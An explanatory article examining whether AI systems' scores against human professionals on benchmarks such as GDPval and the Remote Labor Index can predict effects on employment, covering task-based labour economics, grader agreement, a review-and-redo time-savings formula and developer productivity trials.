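# Can AI's scores against human workers predict its effect on jobs?

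## The steps from a test score to a jobs forecast

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs usually start from a measure of what AI systems can do. Some researchers give the same task to an AI system and a human professional, then ask experts in the field which result is better. Others rate how much AI could help with each task in an occupation. Economists, governments and journalists then use these results to predict which occupations AI will change most, and sometimes how many jobs will be lost.

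Two figures from OpenAI can serve as an example. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare AI and human work on a sample of professional tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the professional or better 47.6% of the time. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) put 18% of US jobs in a group at higher risk of automation in the short term. Combining the two figures gives a familiar kind of claim, that AI matches experts on 48% of tasks and so 18% of jobs are at risk.

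Richmond based the 18% on estimates of how much of each job AI could do, how much the job needs a human, and how strongly customers would respond to lower prices, rather than on AI's test scores. It also warned that the categories are "not job-loss forecasts". Still, it is easy to go straight from test scores to job losses. Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar* moved from the GDPval percentages to replacing human jobs within a few lines, though it did note that OpenAI was being cautious on that subject.

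Predicting AI's effect on jobs from its test scores requires at least seven inferences. An analyst at a small firm that prepares sales forecasts for shops can serve as an example.

1. The score: experts liked the AI's forecasts on a sample of test requests, so the AI will do as well on the analyst's real requests, which may be vaguer and depend on things nobody wrote down.
2. Time saved: the AI's forecast is good, so the firm saves time. But somebody has to write the request, check the result and redo it when it is wrong.
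3. The task rating: AI saves time in these cases, so a researcher can mark "preparing sales forecasts" as a task AI can help with, for every analyst in the country.
4. The occupation score: AI can help with so many of the analyst's tasks, so the occupation as a whole gets a number, usually some kind of average. The average treats each task as if it could go to the AI without disturbing the rest.
5. Adoption: the occupation scores high, so firms will use AI in it. They first have to pay for it, trust it and change how they work.
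6. Demand: forecasts get cheaper, and the shops order either the same number as before or a good many more.
7. Employment and pay: the firm ends up with fewer analysts, or more, or the same analysts doing other things, and pays them differently.

Slow adoption and the need to check the AI's work make the effect on jobs smaller than one would predict from the score, while a rise in orders can turn a loss of jobs into a gain. A new model can raise the score as soon as it is released, but a firm's contracts and habits take longer to change.

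### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A forecast links test scores to jobs through tasks because economists have analyzed work in terms of tasks for more than twenty years. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of them a computer could do. They concluded that it could do the "routine" ones, which a machine can carry out by following explicit rules. Computers can replace workers in routine tasks. In problem-solving and complex communication, computers and workers are complements, which means that improving one raises the value of the other. For example, a lawyer does better legal research with a fast and complete search of the literature.

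Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, but, as Autor and colleagues point out, they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out change. The effect on tellers depends on how well the remaining tasks can substitute for the automated ones. Autor and colleagues assume the two kinds of task are imperfect substitutes, in which case a fall in the price of routine work does not eliminate demand for other work.

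Their division between routine and non-routine tasks is dated. In 2003 they classed driving through city traffic and reading messy handwriting as human tasks because nobody could write down the rules. Recent AI systems learn implicit rules from large amounts of data. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) therefore consider the old division insufficient for generative AI, which can do cognitive tasks that used to count as non-routine. Economists still assess automation task by task.

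Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, added the creation of new tasks to this approach. Technology displaces workers from some tasks, but it also creates others in which people have the advantage, and this "reinstatement effect" raises the demand for labour. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give app developers, data scientists and drone pilots as examples of new work. Automation can also raise the demand for labour by making production much cheaper, because output can then grow and require more workers for the tasks that machines have not taken. When the machine is only slightly better than the person it replaces, workers lose the task and the savings are too small to create much demand for them elsewhere. Economists call this "so-so automation".

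Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) write in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that, among existing tasks, those a technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while the complementary tasks it does not perform tend to gain value. Testing AI on today's tasks helps show which ones may lose value, but it gives only indirect evidence about which may gain and none about tasks that do not exist yet.

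### O*NET, exposure and two kinds of validity

Researchers who apply the task view to a whole economy need a list of tasks, and most use O*NET, a free database that profiles over 900 occupations and contains more than 19,000 task statements. The U.S. Department of Labor, which sponsors O*NET, says the information comes from ongoing surveys of workers and, in some cases, from occupation experts. A software developer's entry includes training users and meeting with management as well as writing code. O*NET connects the steps of the forecast because the GDPval experts matched their test requests to its task statements, the people who rate occupations rate the same statements, and employment statistics can be matched to its occupations. A task missing from the list is therefore left out of every later step.

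Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or help with an occupation's tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely used version, from 2023, as the share of an occupation's tasks that a tool built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can assist with. A teacher's work, for example, is partly exposed because AI can write lesson plans and grade assignments, but the teacher still has to be in the classroom. Lund and colleagues call such scores "signals, not forecasts".

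An exposure score doesn't show whether AI will automate a worker's tasks or augment the worker. A chatbot that settles a customer's complaint with no employee involved has automated the task, while software that helps an accountant finish the same books sooner has augmented the accountant. The distinction is less simple in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), which describes how ride-hailing technology removes the expertise from the job but keeps the driver. In accounting, technology removes the supporting tasks and the expertise stays. Autor writes that exposure is "not a sufficient statistic" for either outcome, so two occupations with the same score can have quite different futures.

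In the theory of testing, a score can lack construct validity or predictive validity. A score has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) borrows an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who note that AI systems do well on the bar exam but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A score has predictive validity if it forecasts later outcomes that were not used to build it. For example, a school entrance exam has predictive validity if pupils with high marks go on to do well in lessons.

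How well a test measures a skill can differ from how well it predicts an outcome. An entrance exam made of crossword puzzles would be a poor measure of scholarship but might still pick out the pupils who later do well. A test could also measure exactly how well an AI system drafts contracts and be useless for predicting how many lawyers will have work in five years.

Neither kind of validity is easy to establish for AI. One common check on construct validity is whether a test agrees with another test of the same thing. But according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), few if any benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI) have passed this kind of check themselves, so a new benchmark may agree with a bad one. Machine-learning researchers sometimes use the term "predictive validity" more loosely. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tests it by forecasting scores on economic benchmarks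 from scores on other benchmarks, with no outcome from outside the tests. A benchmark could pass that test and have no bearing on employment.

### Why test capability at all

Despite the many weak points in these steps, capability tests can provide evidence earlier than economic data. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread because regulations, cultures and procedures had to change with them. They therefore call figures on AI adoption, and on the economic growth it brings, "lagging indicators". Researchers can test a model as soon as it comes out, before anyone has adopted it. The result also concerns that particular model, whereas a fall in hiring may have many causes.

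The employment data also have problems. Lee (2026), in *Position*, notes that government statistics often rest on surveys with declining response rates, contain little detail on tasks, and appear after long delays. A government that waits for clear evidence in these statistics could be years late in helping the people affected.

This is a good argument for running the tests but a weaker one for trusting them as forecasts, because an early indicator is useful only if the outcome it is meant to predict usually follows. Economists watch building permits because builders who take them out mostly go on to build, as decades of figures confirm. Tests like GDPval are too new to have such a record.

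Lee also raises the opposing worry that "capability does not imply adoption". Whether a firm uses AI depends on costs, data, rules, what managers believe and what workers will accept. Firms put AI where they expect the highest returns, and a shortage of workers can be a reason to buy it. A researcher who later found both AI and unfilled vacancies in such firms could easily conclude that AI caused the vacancies, when the shortage had led the firms to buy AI. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* distinguishes a task from a job, using radiologists as an example. They read scans, but they also check them against patients' histories, decide how urgent they are, explain the results and sign the reports.

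Lee proposes that every prediction specify its outcome, its level (a worker, a firm, an occupation, a country) and its time horizon. Some of the most alarming claims meet that standard better than the cautious-sounding ones. Chicago Booth Review reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs and raise the unemployment rate to between 10% and 20%. The word "could" softens the warning, but it includes an outcome and a deadline, so people can check it after five years. They can't check a claim that "18% of jobs are at risk" without knowing what the jobs are at risk of and by when.

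### Ranking, size and sign

Claims that meet Lee's standard still differ in how much they require of a score. The least demanding claim ranks occupations by how much AI will affect them. Only the order of the scores matters for this, not their units, and an official deciding where to look first may need nothing else. But the occupations most exposed to AI may not lose the most jobs. Richmond notes that court reporters rank in the top five on some exposure measures, although in most jurisdictions the law still requires a human to certify each transcript. Some administrative jobs with only moderate exposure may be at greater risk if their central tasks are exposed and nobody insists on a human doing them.

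The size of the effect on jobs is much harder to predict. A win-or-tie rate of 47.6% is a share of graded pieces of work, and there is no fixed way to convert that into a number of jobs. Richmond's 18% is a share of employment, but it covers all jobs in occupations with certain features, and anywhere from hardly any to all of those jobs could go. Losses could also exceed 18%, because another 24% of jobs are in a group that Richmond expects to reorganise, where people remain necessary but their number may still decline.

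Exposure alone doesn't determine whether employment rises or falls. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* describes accountants and engineers as exposed and likely to grow in number, and payroll clerks as likely to keep declining. According to Richmond, the direction depends largely on demand. Suppose AI cuts the labour in each sales forecast by a fifth, so that work that took 100 hours now takes 80. If lower prices bring in 10% more orders, the firm needs 88 hours and has too many analysts. If they bring in 40% more, it needs 112 hours and has to hire. The AI's test score is the same in both cases, but the firm needs more labour only if orders rise by more than 25%.

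Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. If AI takes over the simpler parts of the analyst's job, the remaining expertise may earn more, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain. If it instead lets people with less training produce good forecasts, more people can compete for the work, and the firm may employ more analysts but pay each less.

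## How AI systems are scored against human professionals

A jobs forecast starts by assuming that an AI's score on sample tasks shows how well it would do real work. GPT-5.5 scored very differently on two well-known tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports that the model did as well as a human professional or better in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's on tasks drawn from paid work, so a forecaster could plausibly start from either number.

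### GDPval

To make GDPval's tasks represent a large part of the economy, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations, usually five, whose workers earn the most in total. They had GPT-4o classify each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital, weighted the tasks by importance, relevance and frequency, and kept occupations with a digital share of at least 60%. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. GDPval doesn't test the non-digital work, which may make up as much as 40% of an occupation.

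Experts from these occupations then wrote the tasks. They had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work that the expert produced. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote, using a spreadsheet of prices and looking up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. Other experts reviewed each task about five times before it went into the set. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has released 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores in the paper come from these.

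An expert from the same occupation graded the results by reading the request and ranking two or more pieces of work without being told who or what produced them. A comparison took more than an hour. Each model answered each request three times, and three experts graded each answer, for nine gradings per task. The graders could sometimes guess where a piece of work came from, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

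The win-or-tie rate counts a tie as a success, which can hide differences between models. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham listed one version of GPT-5.2 at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties) and another at 71% (50% wins and 21% ties). The versions differ by three points on the combined rate but by ten on wins. Brand and Burnham still prefer the combined rate because some tasks leave little room to do better than the human.

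The best score rose from 47.6% in the 2025 paper, for Claude Opus 4.1, to 70.9% in December 2025, for GPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025). By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. There is reason for caution because OpenAI runs the test and sells some of the models in it, although its own paper ranked a competitor's model first.

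OpenAI's launch announcements then stopped giving this figure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) instead gives ratings from GDPval-AA, another company's version of the test, which ranks models against each other. The evaluation tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, leave out GDPval altogether. The 84.9% from April is therefore the score of a model OpenAI has since replaced twice.

### The Remote Labor Index

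*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) draws on the freelance market rather than economic statistics. The researchers hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After several rounds of review they had 240 projects, most of them from these freelancers. Each project includes the brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an engagement ring with its stone changed to a different cut. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover.

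The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. The average price was $633 and the median was $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether the AI's version satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

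The best AI agent in October 2025, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or 38 projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

| Model | Reported | GDPval, win-or-tie rate | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% | – |
| Manus | October 2025 | – | 2.5% |
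| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 (GDPval) | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | – | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 (GDPval), July 2026 (Remote Labor Index) | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | – | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | – | 15.8% |

Better testing conditions explain some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but probably only a small part. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with over 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Brand and Burnham report that the Center had already made major upgrades when it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored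 only about 4%.

Small differences between models mean little on a test of this size. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Fable 5's lead is large enough to reflect a real difference.

### Why GPT-5.5 gets 84.9% on one test and 6.3% on the other

Critics of GDPval often say, fairly, that its requests spell everything out, whereas real clients are vague. OpenAI itself calls the tasks "well-specified". But complete instructions can't explain the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores, because the Remote Labor Index provides them too. The freelancer who did each job supplied the brief and the files, and reviewers checked that nothing was missing. Brand and Burnham describe both tests as giving the AI all the information it needs. This probably makes both scores higher than they would be in an office.

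The length of the projects doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for the models, although the projects take people about four times as long on average as the GDPval tasks. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by the hours a professional had needed, the models did no better on the short ones. If length were the main obstacle, GPT-5.5 should have passed many of the projects that take a person an afternoon.

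GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also have different standards for passing. GDPval graders only choose the better piece of work, which may not be good enough to use. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI's work has to be acceptable to a client, and evaluators know which version is the professional's. This may lower the scores, but probably not by much, because GDPval's rule is harsher in one respect. An answer that a client would happily accept still loses if the human's is a little better. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the answers with which GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Asking whether a client would accept the work might well have raised GPT-5's GDPval score.

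The best-supported explanation is that the benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval mostly consists of research and writing tasks, delivered as documents, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video, audio and 3D models, partly because evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening. Within the index, where the graders and the grading rule stay the same, success depended heavily on the type of project. Mazeika and colleagues found that the early successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing, data retrieval and code for interactive charts. The agents did badly in architecture, game development and web development, where a worker has to look at or use what they have made and fix what is wrong.

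The kind of work is hard to separate from the number of parts in a project. A typical GDPval task requires one file. A Remote Labor Index project may require a floor plan, several furniture layouts and a set of pictures, all showing the same room, and one missing or contradictory part can make the whole project fail. Of the AI deliverables that Mazeika and colleagues examined, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% included corrupted files and 14.8% were inconsistent across files. Some had more than one of these faults.

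If an AI had an 85% chance of getting each part of a project right, and its errors on different parts were unrelated, the project would need about 17 parts before the chance of getting everything right fell to 6%. Few of the projects seem to have that many, so the AI is probably also worse at each part. To separate this from the effect of having many parts, someone would have to compare projects of the same kind that differ only in how many deliverables they ask for.

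The human baselines may also differ. GDPval's experts wrote their answers for the test, while the freelancers sold samples of finished jobs and may have picked ones they were proud of. Better samples are harder to match, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 80 points.

GDPval is probably the more relevant test for the analyst who prepares sales forecasts, because it uses files and questions like the ones in that job. The Remote Labor Index is more relevant for someone who makes product animations. Neither percentage applies to "remote work" or "knowledge work" in general.

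### How far the graders agree

Two experts who graded the same GDPval answer agreed 71% of the time. A win for the AI scores 1, a tie scores a half and a loss scores 0, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two graders' scores. Graders who chose between win and loss by coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

Disagreement of this kind pulls a model's score towards 50%. If graders chose at random, every model would win about half its comparisons and appear to match the professionals. A score of 47.6% is therefore weaker evidence that a model matches experts than it seems. A score of 84.9% doesn't have this problem, because random grading would be very unlikely to produce it unless graders declared many ties.

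Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project in that first round failed, and two evaluators who rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure shows that the evaluators agreed most of the work was unacceptable, but it is little evidence that they would pick out the same few successes. Evaluators also judged which of two AI deliverables was better, with three possible answers. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and directly contradicted each other in only 5.9% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

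Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using AI models as graders. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between human experts. The grader was itself an OpenAI model, and it did worse on answers from strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often favour their own work.

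The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens a project's files and decides whether a client would accept them. It tuned the judge until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tested it on two models not used in the tuning. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, against 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, against 8.33%. These pass rates were two to three times the human rates, but the judge still ranked the models in almost the same order as the human evaluators, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match).

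One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can make mistakes. A client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and today's AI agents are weakest at this kind of work with software, so the AI judge has some of the same weaknesses as the AI worker. The judge's errors also grew as the models improved, because newer models produce work that looks right at first glance.

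The newest GDPval figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses OpenAI's tasks but gives each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, based on how often its work beats that of other models. A panel of judges makes the comparisons; an earlier version used a single AI model, Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, too wide to tell which of the three is best. The scale is anchored to another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is set at 1600. No human professional is rated, so the ratings can show that one model is better than another but not how either compares with a person.

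Even the ranking of AI models can depend on the test. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's overall index but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have scored lower on GDPval-AA simply because it did less work on each answer.

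### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Forecasters often use the length of a task as a measure of its difficulty. A popular method, time-horizon analysis, rates a model by the longest task it can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a human. If length tracks difficulty in all kinds of jobs, forecasters can predict that AI will take over hour-long tasks, then day-long tasks, then week-long ones, and that the jobs with the shortest tasks will change first.

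GDPval gives this idea some support. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest for tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that time-horizon analysis doesn't fit the index's data. An MIT study, in which workers rated AI's performance on job tasks, also found a nearly flat relationship between task length and AI's success. The study contrasts "crashing waves", in which AI quickly masters one group of tasks while the rest stay out of reach, with a "rising tide", in which it improves at tasks of every length at once.

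The number of hours a job takes a person often has little to do with what makes it hard for a machine. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects in the Remote Labor Index and concluded that the long ones mainly involve many fiddly details. One freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds, with five animations. Transcribing a piece of music or testing a video game may take a skilled person much less time, but the Center for AI Safety lists both among the jobs that current models can't do. The same models can take minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

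The two findings may be compatible. When tasks are alike, as in coding, a longer one usually has more steps and more chances to go wrong, and the Center accepts that time horizons work there. GDPval's tasks are also fairly alike, since most of them end in a document or a spreadsheet. In a mixture of animation, music and architecture, success depends more on the kind of task than on its length. The evidence that length has no effect on the Remote Labor Index is also thin. GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects, and once these are divided among several lengths, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

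Both tests also depend on people's own reports of how long the work took. GDPval's reviewers checked the times, and Brand and Burnham note that the freelancers' hours are consistent with what clients paid.

A forecaster therefore can't safely assume that jobs with short tasks will change first. The assumption is more reasonable within one kind of work, such as programming, than between different kinds, such as translation and animation.

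### The work that the tests leave out

The 220 public GDPval tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count, or about 14%. The 1,470 are presumably the tasks listed for the 44 occupations, not all of O*NET's tasks. The public tasks cover a larger share of the broader categories, with 26 of 41 work activities and 25 of 35 skills. But with only five tasks per occupation, a 60% win rate may reflect three easy tasks and two hard ones, and a different five could give a quite different result. The scores for single occupations, which a jobs forecast needs most, are therefore the least reliable part of the test.

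The missing tasks also differ systematically from those tested. GDPval leaves out physical work, work that needs private personal data or a company's own software, work that relies heavily on unwritten knowledge, and communication between people. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out work that involves talking with the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. For the analyst, both tests would leave out the phone call in which a shop owner explains that last year's figures are wrong because the shop was closed for a month.

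Other tests also cover a limited range of work. APEX-Agents, which Brand and Burnham also reviewed, hides the relevant documents among irrelevant ones, which is closer to real office work. But its 480 tasks come only from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, all highly paid professions. Many earlier tests of AI agents concentrate on programming or on research and writing on the web. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford who mapped agent benchmarks onto US jobs found a similar bias towards programming. An average of all the available tests would therefore mostly reflect how well AI does software work.

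OpenAI tested the effect of vaguer requests by cutting the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, so that they no longer explained where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem or what the result should look like. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so the size of the drop can't be compared with the main scores. It also doesn't show how a newer model would do, or how much worse a human, who could have asked for the missing details, would have done with the same vague requests.

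In all three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the AI can't ask questions. It gets one request, works alone and hands in one set of results, while an employee can check what the boss meant, show a draft and revise it. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as its scores improve, but they don't think a perfect score would mean it could replace whole professions. They expect something like what has already happened in programming, where people spend less time doing the work themselves and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the result. Epoch also found a smaller flaw in GDPval, which is that about 5% of the tasks are written from a point in time that has now passed, such as a request to forecast the energy market for the first half of 2025. A model with web access can look up what happened, so it may do better on these tasks than the expert could have done at the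 time.

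## From a winning score to time and money saved

A win-or-tie rate of 84.9% doesn't mean that a firm cuts the time spent on the work by 84.9%, because an expert still has to check the AI's output and redo what fails. In the appendix to the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for the time and money saved after those steps.

### The review-and-redo formula

Suppose an expert gives a task to the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task alone if the result falls short. The expected time is

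M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert spends reviewing its work, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert would need without AI. The expert always spends M and R, but spends H only when the model fails. Dividing H by the expected time gives the speed-up, and a speed-up below 1 means that the AI has slowed the expert down.

On the 220 public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, which is 90 times faster than the expert if one ignores quality and checking. But its win rate was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the expert only 1.12 times faster, saving 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. The cost advantage shrinks similarly, from 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times cheaper.

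The expert could also ask the model again after a failure. With up to n tries, the expected time becomes

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

The first part is the time spent on the model's attempts, which end as soon as one succeeds. The second part accounts for the chance that all n attempts fail and the expert has to do the task. As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the expected time approaches (M + R) / w. For GPT-5 this is about 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39.

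Both versions save time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which is about 28% with these averages. GPT-4o's win rate was only 12.5%, so it would have slowed the expert to 0.87 times normal speed with one try. With repeated tries, the expert would have worked at 0.46 times normal speed, because they would have had to read eight answers, on average, to get one good one.

### What a higher score adds

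Patwardhan and colleagues stop at GPT-5, but the formula also works with newer scores, such as GPT-5.5's 84.9%. If M and R are the same as for GPT-5, the expected time falls to about 174 minutes, a 2.3-fold speed-up. The last two rows of the table combine other win rates with the checking times from 2025, so they are not OpenAI's figures.

| Win rate | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries | Basis |
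|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 0.87 | 0.46 | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 1.12 | 1.39 | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 2.3 | 3.0 | calculated from the formula |
| 100% (a perfect score) | 3.6 | 3.6 | calculated from the formula |

Even with a perfect score, the expert would be less than four times faster, because checking would still take 109 minutes. At GPT-5's win rate, the expert spends an average of 246 minutes redoing failed work, so a better model can save a lot of time. At a win rate of 84.9%, redoing takes only 61 minutes, and the expert spends most of the time checking. Above that win rate, faster checking would save more time than a higher score.

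The 2.3 speed-up depends on whether w includes ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as how often graders rate the model's work better than the human's, which excludes ties, but OpenAI labels GPT-5.5's 84.9% "wins or ties". If ties made up 14 to 21 points of that score, as they did for GPT-5.2, counting only wins would reduce the speed-up to between 1.6 and 1.7.

Including ties makes more sense, since an expert has no reason to redo work that is as good as their own. The same reasoning applies to the many losing answers that were still good enough to use. If the expert redid only the bad or catastrophic ones, about 29% of GPT-5's losses, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. Lowering the standard from "as good as the expert" to "good enough to use" would save almost as much time as replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5.

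Using averages probably overstates the speed-up, because models win less often on longer tasks. If a model succeeds on a task that takes an expert two hours but fails on one that takes ten, its win rate is 50%. The formula with averages then gives six hours of work for the expert to redo, when the actual figure is ten.

### What the formula leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. About 3% of GPT-5's losing answers, or a little under 2% of all its answers, contained such mistakes. GPT-5 saves about $54 per task on average. If the expert caught none of these mistakes, the savings would disappear once each mistake cost about $3,000. A careful expert would catch many of them, and the formula also leaves out the catastrophic mistakes people make.

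The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the request. With GPT-5, spending 44 minutes writing it would use up the whole saving. With GPT-5.5, the expert would have almost four hours to spare.

Other omissions make AI look worse than it is. Human work often needs checking too, by the worker or a supervisor. If reviewing it also took 109 minutes, GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.2 and GPT-5.5's from 2.3 to 2.7. The formula also assumes that the expert redoes the whole task after every failure, though an expert could often repair the AI's draft.

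The biggest uncertainty is the 109 minutes, which is how long graders took the first time they judged a task. They had to read a request somebody else had written and compare at least two pieces of work. An employee who wrote the request would probably check the answer faster, and faster still with practice. But the graders could see a professional's finished work, which makes mistakes easier to spot, and an employee usually can't. If checking took half as long, the speed-up would be 3.4 at a win rate of 84.9% and almost 7 with a perfect score.

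Few firms could skip checking AI's work altogether. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

The model's running time may also matter more than it did with GPT-5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.5 took 40 minutes on a GDPval task, its speed-up would be 1.9. But the expert can do something else while the model works, so a long run delays the result without adding much labour.

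### Trials with software developers

The formula adds up separate estimates of how long each step takes. A randomised trial measures the total directly, including the time people spend writing requests, waiting and fixing mistakes.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran the best-known trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

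The formula suggests one possible reason. Developers who know a project well can make a change quickly, so H is small, but they still need time to read code they didn't write. If a change takes an hour to make by hand and half an hour to check, the AI has to succeed on more than half of its attempts to save any time. Experts may therefore gain less from AI on familiar tasks than the GDPval averages suggest, and may gain a lot on unfamiliar ones.

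Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals range from a clear time saving to a 9% increase in time, so the trial can't rule out that AI made no difference.

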